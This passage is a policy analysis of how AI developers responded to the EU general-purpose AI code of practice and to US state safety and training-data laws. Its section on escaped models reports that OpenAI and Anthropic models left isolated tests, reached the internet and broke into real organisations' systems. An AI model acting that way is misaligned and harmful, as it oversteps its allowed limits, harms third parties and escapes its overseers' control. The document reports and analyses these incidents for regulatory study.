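Usefulness grades are mostly lower than transparency grades because the documents are hard to find and hard to act on. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google used one document for the whole "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", although the models in it differ. Anthropic and Mistral did better by publishing separate summaries for models in the same family.

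The lab concluded that most providers were trying to tick boxes instead of complying. It may be right, but a C grade is not a legal finding. The researchers set their own weights and reward optional information, and Mozilla, which supported the work, campaigns for more openness about training data. Only the AI Office can decide whether a vague summary breaks the law. The missing domain lists are a clearer case, because the template calls for specific information that the companies did not supply.

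### Did refusing the Copyright chapter predict a worse summary?

xAI's grades are about the same as Google's and slightly better than OpenAI's for usefulness. Meta's match those of most Anthropic summaries. A company's public stand on the Copyright chapter therefore says almost nothing about how it filled in the template.

Nine companies that signed the whole code (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 39 of the 46 models on the list of missing summaries, while xAI and Meta, which did not sign the whole code, account for none. This does not show that xAI and Meta comply better in general. Google alone releases far more models than xAI does, so it has more chances to miss a summary. The summary is also a legal duty outside the code, and a company that had publicly rejected the code may have been especially careful not to break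 the law as well.

The signatories' C grades are evidence against treating a signature as agreement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accepted the Copyright chapter, then disclosed as little about their data as the companies that refused it. Either all these companies dislike disclosure about equally, or they copied a minimal standard from one another. The first explanation supports part of the claim about industry resentment, but it also makes Meta's and xAI's refusals weak evidence of who resents disclosure most.

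Chinese developers followed a similar course some months later. In August the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, with results from C+ to D. None of these companies had publicly objected to European copyright rules.

### A German benchmark of documentation

A second comparison covers documentation more broadly. Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and digital services company, tests language models for use in public offices. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 models on 21 questions about their documentation, with a maximum of 42 points. The questions cover topics such as a model's architecture, training data, energy use and intended uses.

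Models from companies that had signed the code averaged 27.6 points and those from other companies averaged 26.3, a difference Dalerci and colleagues call marginal. Almost all of it came from questions about use and deployment, where signatories earned 63% of the possible points and non-signatories 47%. Non-signatories scored higher on training data (51% against 45%) and on computing power and energy (17% against 6%).

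Dalerci and colleagues think the mix of companies explains this pattern better than the code does. The signatories in their sample were Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to models and need published usage rules for their customers. The non-signatories include more research laboratories and open projects, which have to describe how a model works when they release its weights. The sample also includes many models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which came out before the code existed, so the benchmark describes the habits of companies that later signed and cannot show what signing changed.

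The benchmark also shows why marks from different audits shouldn't be compared directly. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 31 out of 42 in MÖVE, joint third among the 39 models, but got a D and an F in the Dublin audit. Both results can be fair, because Phi-4's general documentation is good by industry standards but its data summary was thin. Apertus came first in MÖVE with 38 points and near the top in Dublin, but it was built with the AI Act in mind, so its high marks in both are little evidence that the two scales are comparable.

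### What outsiders can see of the safety duties

The Safety and Security chapter requires a safety framework and a report on each model. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own frameworks. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could impose fines, OpenAI also set out how its safety work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

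Companies file full reports with the AI Office, but the public depends on summaries. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, has asked for later versions of the code to give more detail on when developers should release these summaries and what they should contain. Until that is clear, an outsider who finds no published summary cannot easily say whether the developer has broken a promise.

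The main account of compliance comes from the regulator. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it to assess and reduce systemic risks. From August 2025 the AI Office received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve their practices. The leading laboratories did less about training-data summaries in the same months. But the Commission has an interest in presenting its voluntary code as a success. A company can also implement a commitment badly, and the dialogues would have been unnecessary if practices had already been good enough.

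Developers also had reason to be unsure what parts of the chapter required. The European Commission published the study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026, almost 15 months after companies came under the safety duties. It covers only the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. A company must assign four tasks (overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done) and describe the arrangement in its framework. The study says this measure needed clarification most and offers a checklist.

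### The signatories' taskforce

The AI Office chairs a taskforce where it meets signatories to apply the code consistently. The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered both copyright and safety, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

On copyright, the office went over the duty in Measure 1.3 to publish information about web crawlers and notify rightsholders when that information changes. Three weeks later, the Dublin researchers still found companies that did not name their crawlers in their summaries. A company might name them on another page, which would satisfy the code but leave the summary incomplete.

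On safety, the AI Office described how information about a model's real-world use could add to a developer's pre-release tests. For example, a developer would monitor whether people had found a way to use a chatbot to plan cyberattacks, and revise its risk assessment if they had. Microsoft had asked the drafters not to extend duties to products built on a model, and this kind of monitoring comes close to what it opposed.

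The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk clauses" in companies' safety frameworks. A developer may have promised to release a model with a certain dangerous ability only if strong safeguards are in place. If a rival releases a similar model without them, a marginal-risk clause lets the developer relax its own safeguards, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little danger. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Digital Magazin reported that pointing to a competitor will not be enough, but that the office had not yet settled how to judge whether the competitor's model is less safe. A company could therefore lower its standards while still following its framework, and few outsiders would notice.

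### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies.

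The requests covered both sets of duties. On copyright, the office wrote to companies that had neither published a detailed training-data summary nor joined its informal talks, and asked them to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to supply the missing summaries. On safety, it asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office's first questions therefore included external evaluation, which companies had resisted most consistently during the drafting.

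A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying duty. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. The Act gives these firms the right to complain that a provider has breached its documentation, copyright or safety duties.

The AI Office seems to have sent its first copyright requests to companies that had done nothing, since laboratories that had published even a C-grade summary were not among the recipients. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says that the office is now investigating compliance with the summary duty more generally. If the office accepts the summaries that the large companies have published, the duty will be much less burdensome in practice than the template suggests, and future objections to it will be harder to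 justify. If it insists on the lists of domains, companies will face the exposure to lawsuits that they have so far avoided.

### Escaped models and the planned investigations

The most serious enforcement so far concerns safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that an outside testing partner, Irregular, had left the models connected to the internet by mistake. The models got in mainly through weak passwords and badly protected services.

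Both companies had signed the Safety and Security chapter. The incidents do not prove that they broke it, since signatories commit to testing for dangerous abilities and both companies made the failures public. But the incidents show that a company can sign the chapter, publish a framework and have a team of evaluators, and still lose control of a test.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. In October, the Commission had asked them for details of the breaches, including whether organisations in the EU had been affected. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests, received the replies on 24 November, and also wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments. The Commission has officially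 confirmed only the requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

A case may depend on whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during tests, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. People who spoke to Bloomberg described a related theory, that the escapes might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies have good reason to contest both readings, because either would extend the safety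 duties into their laboratories.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, has taken a harder tone. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and that competition might push companies to release products without enough testing.

### Have firms kept the safety duties better?

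Firms have probably been quicker to act on the safety duties than on the disclosure duties. Both sets of duties began on the same day, but the leading laboratories were talking to the AI Office about systemic risk during months in which they published no training-data summaries. This fits the claim that they objected more to disclosure. It also fits the explanation that they already had safety teams and written frameworks, while none had a completed summary template. The rush of summaries before August 2026 suggests that firms were responding more to the prospect of a fine than to a change in their views on disclosure.

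The record is not enough to rank the two sets of duties by the quality of firms' work. An outsider can check a finished training-data summary against a form. Judging safety work requires access to the model and the company, because its quality depends on whether the tests would catch a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards would hold. A D+ for a vague summary would therefore not be comparable to a D+ for weak safeguards. The consequences also differ, since a bad summary leaves a publisher unsure what was in the training data, whereas the failed tests of July ended with break-ins at real organisations.

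## Do firms also resist safety laws without copyright duties, and disclosure laws without safety duties?

Every developer that fought over the EU code faced copyright and safety duties at the same time, so its conduct in Europe doesn't fully show which duties it opposed. California and New York have handled the two separately, in laws on catastrophic risk that don't cover copyright or training data and bills on training data that don't cover catastrophic risk. If copyright and disclosure duties cause most of the resistance to safety rules, we would expect little opposition to the catastrophic-risk laws.

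Some resistance to a safety-only law would be consistent with the weaker claim that firms dislike copyright duties more. But separating copyright duties from safety rules is supposed to keep firms' support for the safety rules, and that can work only if firms accept those rules on their own.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version both chambers passed that August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set strict rules for developers of the largest AI models. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its planned tests and safeguards. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at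 least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to stop a company before anyone had been hurt.

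The bill imposed no copyright duty and did not require developers to describe their training data. The industry still fought it harder than any other AI bill in California that year, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Google told lawmakers that the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, a startup incubator, warning that its vague language could "kill California tech".

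Meta objected to the substance of the safety duties. In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that the bill mandated meeting standards that did not yet exist and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In May, trade associations had sent the state senate a joint letter, published by SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association. They opposed an early version of the bill that required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training began, and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue.

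OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It supported the aim of safe development but argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle risks such as chemical and biological weapons, because these were a matter of national security. It also feared that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Congress had passed no such rules, so OpenAI's preference for federal rules may have been a way to avoid regulation. But even if its stated reasons were a pretext, the bill it opposed contained only safety duties.

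Some in the industry did support the bill. Elon Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass it, and Anthropic decided that the amended bill was probably worth having. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models and applied strict standards to even their most basic functions.

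### Anthropic's explanation of the opposition

Anthropic made a version of the bundling argument a year before the EU code came out. In a letter to an Assembly committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said that much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from provisions that were unrelated or not essential to the bill's "safety core", and that it would support the bill if lawmakers removed or changed them.

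Anthropic's list of those provisions began with the state's power to set standards for safety protocols and to sue before any harm had occurred, followed by the new agency that would help define those standards. Only the last group was extraneous, as copyright duties might be in a safety law. It included a rule on uniform prices for cloud computing and AI models, some labour-law provisions, and a duty on cloud companies to collect information about their customers.

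Anthropic proposed deleting the unrelated provisions, and spent most of its letter on enforcement. It wanted the state to require every frontier developer to publish a safety protocol but let the developer decide what it contained. The state would punish only missing protocols, dishonesty and imminent dangers unless a catastrophe happened, in which case a developer with a poor protocol would share the liability. Anthropic thought the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe methods, because a regulator might choose the wrong ones. It had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. This serious argument is about how to regulate catastrophic risk, so moving other subjects into a separate law would not answer it.

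Lawmakers accepted part of the advice. They dropped the proposed agency, gave some of its work to a smaller board, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. The bill they passed omits the pricing rule but keeps the duty on cloud companies. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though it remained uneasy about the audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders.

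OpenAI wrote its letter of opposition on the same day and mentioned neither the pricing rule nor the duty on cloud companies, so deleting them was very unlikely to win its support. The amendments changed the position of a company that already accepted state safety regulation in principle, but not that of OpenAI, which wanted federal rules.

Anthropic's August letter also makes the best case by a developer for keeping safety laws narrow. Anthropic argued that lawmakers should keep rules on catastrophic risk as "clean" as possible, because the field would suffer badly if people came to associate it with burdensome or illogical requirements. It thought Wiener's side had underrated this danger until very late. The argument applies equally to a copyright chapter attached to a safety code and to a badly designed safety duty.

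### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to report on how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, the bill took a "light-touch approach" and prescribed no particular safety standards. It required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while the SB 53 draft only required them to disclose whether they could.

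The enacted law keeps this approach. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, frontier developers must also publish a report on each new model, including their risk assessment results, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it contains no copyright or training-data duties.

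Developers were much more relaxed about the new bill than they had been about SB 1047. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reported that Silicon Valley did not seem to be at war with the bill this time. Meta, which had attacked SB 1047, called the new bill a step towards balanced regulation but wanted improvements. Anthropic endorsed it, saying that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and that powerful AI would not wait for Washington to agree on federal rules.

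OpenAI still resisted. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, argued that the EU code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering, and warned against duplicate and inconsistent rules.

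OpenAI cited its signature on the EU code as a reason to be excused from SB 53, although the EU code has a Copyright chapter and SB 53 does not. This is some evidence against the claim that copyright duties cause the resistance. OpenAI may have seen no inconsistency, because it had already accepted the costs of complying with the EU code and California's rules would add to them. Still, a company that mainly objected to copyright duties would have welcomed a safety law without them.

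Among trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July draft, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

### Why the second California bill met less opposition

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 mentioned copyright, so copyright cannot explain why they were received differently. A more sympathetic legislature doesn't explain it either, since the state senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0. The most important difference between the bills is what they required a company to do after it found a risk.

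Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that its safeguards against requests for help with a biological weapon sometimes fail. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable and, if it was, could not have released the model. If the company had released it anyway, the attorney general could have sued, and a judge might have decided that the company had not taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, the company must publish the results of its assessment and follow the framework it wrote. It can then release the model, and the state has no general power to overrule its judgment that the risk is acceptable.

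SB 53 therefore takes some staff time and causes a company some embarrassment, whereas a company could have lost a product under SB 1047. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that sponsored both bills, told CalMatters in 2024 that companies were worried about SB 1047 because of liability, which they were not used to. The experience with SB 53 supports Gandhi's view.

SB 53 is also close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. It lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, penalises missing or false disclosures and allows 15 days for most incident reports, the period Anthropic had suggested in place of 72 hours. But it omits Anthropic's proposal to make developers with poor protocols share liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned that if transparency were the only duty, companies could publish very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public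 disapproval.

Wiener had kept one provision in both bills that had little to do with controlling dangerous models, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It did not stop Anthropic from endorsing SB 53. Firms evidently don't mind an unrelated provision if it costs them nothing, but copyright duties are a harder case because they do cost firms something.

### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows the same effect within a single bill. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a safety protocol and an annual independent audit, and it prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like California's safety bills, it had no copyright or training-data duties.

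Industry lobbyists urged Governor Kathy Hochul to remove the prohibition, and she agreed, according to WXXI News' *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). She had opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a text almost identical to SB 53. City & State (2025) reported that lawmakers at first rejected that version as too weak, but eventually agreed on a rewritten bill somewhat stronger than her proposal. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

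The table compares the strictest provisions of the four texts.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases |
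| Highest penalty | 10% of the training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The enacted SB 53 also omits the yearly audit from 2030 that the Assembly committee had added, but the EU's drafters kept external evaluation. Companies in the US and Europe seem to resist outside checks on their safety work more than writing about it. They don't always succeed, since Illinois has passed a frontier safety law that includes independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

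The amended RAISE Act is still slightly tougher than SB 53. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, currently every quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and publish yearly reports. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed the act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Anthropic had objected to a 72-hour deadline and a new agency in 2024, but it evidently did not consider either reason enough to reject a law.

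Others in the industry still opposed the act. Leading the Future, a political spending group, chose Bores as its first named target because of it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, says that Leading the Future was spending millions of dollars and had the personal backing of the investor Marc Andreessen and of Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project supported the act, so its account is partisan. OpenAI supported the act as a company while one of its leaders helped fund a campaign against the person who wrote it, so a company's endorsement does not show that everyone with power in it agrees.

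### OpenAI changes its position on SB 53

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted developers to have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused costly delays to its research.

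Darren Kimura, who heads AI Squared, a seller of AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 about the burden on small companies. Whatever its motive, OpenAI went from opposing a safety law to asking for a stricter one within a year, and copyright had nothing to do with it. A serious accident and the expense of safeguards that its rivals did not yet have to match explain the change better.

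### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data but does not address catastrophic risk. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

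The two California measures are unusually easy to compare because the same governor considered them in the same month, with the same companies lobbying in Sacramento. The safety bill attracted far more opposition than the disclosure bill, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the claim were true. However, the disclosure law was also much weaker, which makes the contrast less damaging to the claim. Its penalties are small, and the high-level summary it requires can leave out nearly everything a rightsholder would want to know.

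The strongest resistance came after the law had passed, when xAI sued California in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets without compensation, compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and set requirements that were too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not finally decide whether it is constitutional.

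xAI's record fits the claim better than any other developer's. Musk backed SB 1047, the company signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, and it then sued over a law that contains nothing but a disclosure duty. It has therefore taken the same side in California as in Europe, which makes it less likely that its partial signature was an accident of European politics.

No other leading developer joined xAI's lawsuit against California's disclosure law. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all publicly opposed SB 1047, the safety bill, and all had reason to fear that a list of datasets would help people sue them. They may have decided that a vague summary would satisfy California, or preferred to let xAI pay for a test case that would benefit them if it succeeded. Staying out of the lawsuit doesn't show that they welcomed the law, but they opposed the safety bill more openly.

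### Two New York disclosure bills

Bores and Gounardes also sponsored a bill on training data, A6578. It would require developers of generative AI to describe their training data, disclose who owns it, and say whether they bought or licensed it, according to *AI transparency bill advances in New York legislature* (Miller, 2025). These requirements resemble those of AB 2013. Because the same two lawmakers sponsored this bill and a safety bill in the same session, the bills' progress can be compared more fairly than that of bills from different states.

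| Stage | RAISE Act | Training-data bill (A6578) |
|---|---|---|
| State Assembly | Passed by June 2025 | Passed on 10 June 2025 |
| State Senate | Passed by June 2025 | Passed on 4 June 2026 |
| Governor | Signed on 19 December 2025, after agreeing on a rewrite | No decision in the bill's record |
| In force | From 1 January 2027 | No |

The training-data bill passed the legislature a year later. FastDemocracy's *A 6578* lists the bill's last action as its return to the Assembly on 4 June 2026, and City & State (2026) also reported that it had passed both chambers. Its slower progress does not show that disclosure is the harder subject, because a bill can wait a year in committee for many reasons, including a legislature that is busy with other AI bills.

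The RAISE Act drew much more public opposition than the training-data bill. Lobbyists persuaded Hochul to remove the act's strictest duty, and a political group spent heavily against its sponsor. But firms may be lobbying quietly against the training-data bill, and they had little reason to spend money on it before it reached the governor's desk. Hochul's decision on that bill, and the lobbying before it, will be better evidence than anything so far.

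Hochul's veto of another bill suggests that lobbying on disclosure can succeed once a bill reaches the governor. The bill, which she vetoed on 20 November 2026, would have required every generative AI system to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it and warned that it might be unconstitutional, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on the bill. Hochul said the bill applied the same rule to every system, including ones that produce art or fiction, and might violate free speech protections.

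The vetoed bill had nothing to do with training data, and compliance would have been cheap, since ChatGPT already displays such a warning. OpenAI's trade group still opposed the bill, which suggests that firms sometimes resist a disclosure duty because they don't want the state to have the power to impose it, whatever it costs. xAI's First Amendment argument against AB 2013 rests on a similar objection. The same argument could apply to safety laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act also work mainly by requiring companies to publish information.

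### The campaign to override state laws

Since 2025 parts of the industry have also tried to remove state AI laws altogether through federal pre-emption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state rules on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal pre-emption.

In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued against. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

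The campaign targeted both state safety laws and state training-data laws. The ten-year ban would have blocked training-data laws such as AB 2013 as well as safety laws. The executive order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Safety frameworks and training-data summaries are both compelled disclosures, so critics can use the order to attack either.

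The campaign for pre-emption did not cover copyright, because copyright in the United States is already federal and states cannot write their own copyright laws. In the same submissions of March 2025, OpenAI and Google separately asked the government to protect their ability to train on copyrighted material. They therefore treated copyright and state safety rules as different problems and wanted relief from both. A company that objected to safety rules only because copyright duties were attached to them would have had little need to ask for pre-emption of state safety laws, since none of those laws contained such duties.

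Companies could also have sought pre-emption to avoid the burden of fifty different sets of safety rules, and a company could want one federal standard without wanting a weak one. The new laws already have different deadlines. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* called the act another unique state standard, in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal law. But the ten-year ban included no federal safety standard to replace the state ones, so companies that supported it were asking for a period without such rules unless Congress acted.

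### The cases side by side

The table sets the American measures beside the EU regime.

| Measure | Subject | Opposition from developers and their lobbyists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety only | Very strong. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic was cautiously favourable, and Musk supported it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Safety only | Moderate. OpenAI lobbied against it and trade groups objected. Anthropic endorsed it | In force since January 2026 |
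| RAISE Act, New York | Safety only | Strong against the first version. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the weakened one | In force from January 2027 |
| AB 2013, California | Disclosure only | Weaker in public while lawmakers considered it. xAI sued after it passed | In force since January 2026 |
| A6578, New York | Disclosure only | No prominent public campaign | Passed both chambers by June 2026 |
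| Accuracy warnings, New York | Disclosure only, about output | Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it | Vetoed in November 2026 |
| AI Act and code of practice, EU | Both | Strong on both subjects. Six of eight leading Western developers signed every chapter, xAI signed one and Meta none | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Firms' resistance follows the strictness of a law more closely than its subject. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act could have kept a model off the market, and developers fought both. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mainly require publication, and leading developers endorsed or tolerated them. AB 2013 requires a vague summary and carries a small penalty, and only xAI challenged it in court. The main exception is the accuracy-warning bill, which the industry opposed even though it was weak.

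One weakness of the comparison is that the safety bills come from different years, and companies changed in between. When lawmakers debated SB 1047, several developers had no safety framework. By the summer of 2025 the leading developers already had one, so SB 53 required little new of them. SB 1047 might have met somewhat less resistance if it had appeared in 2025. Newsom's expert group also gave SB 53 credibility that SB 1047 lacked.

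Most of the leading developers are based in California, where they could threaten to leave or move jobs elsewhere. In New York, they relied more on the governor's power to negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. Governor Hochul used California's SB 53 as the starting point, so the RAISE Act's final form mostly reflects the Californian compromise and is not an independent test of what the industry would accept.

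The EU's safety duties are also much heavier than those American developers have accepted. The code calls for external evaluation and measures that reduce risk, whereas SB 53 calls only for an explanation. Fines under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the AI Act's maximum. The EU regime is stricter than SB 53 but less strict than SB 1047, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, or Meta's mild approval, is weak evidence that firms would accept the European safety rules if the copyright duties were removed.

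The biggest gap in the evidence concerns copyright. American law gives authors no general right to opt out of training, and state lawmakers could not create one. AB 2013 and A6578 therefore require developers to describe their training data but, unlike European opt-outs, don't restrict what they may use. A duty that takes data away from developers should meet more resistance than a duty to describe it, for the same reason that SB 1047 met more resistance than SB 53. No American state has passed a law that takes data away, so the mild response to AB 2013 probably understates how hard firms would fight a strict copyright law without safety duties.

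## Would separating copyright from safety rules preserve agreement?

Supporters of separation have to show that a law on catastrophic risk would meet less opposition if it contained nothing else that developers want to fight, not that developers welcome safety duties.

Supporters of separating copyright from safety rules can give several reasons for trying it. The AI Office depends on developers to report incidents, explain test results and admit outside evaluators, and a company arguing with the office about its training data may be less open about other matters. Copyright rules also change slowly because they depend on court rulings and bargaining between industries, while safety rules may have to change within months of an accident. The copyright talks had already helped delay the code.

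Separating copyright from safety rules may also improve the quality of both. The American think tank ITIF argued in *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that training and output raise distinct copyright problems, and that treating them as one risks over-regulating developers and under-protecting creators. Copyright and catastrophic risk have even less in common than those two problems, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

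These reasons help safety advocates only if safety rules can win enough support without the people who care about copyright.

### A vote in an invented parliament

Suppose a parliament has 100 members and needs 51 votes to pass a law. Safety advocates hold 30 seats, creators' allies 30 and industry's allies 40. Safety advocates and creators' allies each vote for any law that contains their own rules, and for no other. Industry's allies always vote against copyright duties. The table shows the votes in favour of each law.

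| Industry's allies who accept safety duties on their own | Safety law alone | Copyright law alone | Both in one law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 70, passes | 30, fails | 60, passes |
| 21 of 40 | 51, passes | 30, fails | 60, passes |
| None | 30, fails | 30, fails | 60, passes |

Separating the two subjects preserves the safety law only if at least 21 of industry's allies would accept safety duties without copyright rules. The joint law would also pass in that case, so safety advocates gain only industry's consent from separation, while creators lose their law. If industry's allies oppose both subjects, separation defeats both laws.

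The answer also depends on how strict the safety law is. Industry's allies might vote for a duty to publish a safety framework but against a power to stop a release. Developers took roughly the same positions in California and New York. Safety advocates would then have to choose between a mild law that gets 70 votes and a strict law that includes copyright duties and gets 60.

The example probably understates creators' strength in Europe. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called for stronger copyright protection against generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, so 74% of the members who took part voted in favour (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution was not binding, and members can support such a text more easily than a law. Even so, a copyright law might well pass in Europe without help from safety advocates.

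The example also fits the AI Act better than the code. The code is voluntary, so companies can't be outvoted into signing it. Their consent therefore matters more, and they can already sign the safety chapter alone.

The joint law needs votes from almost everyone in both groups that want it. If ten of the creators' allies voted against it because they thought its copyright rules were too weak, it would get 50 votes and fail.

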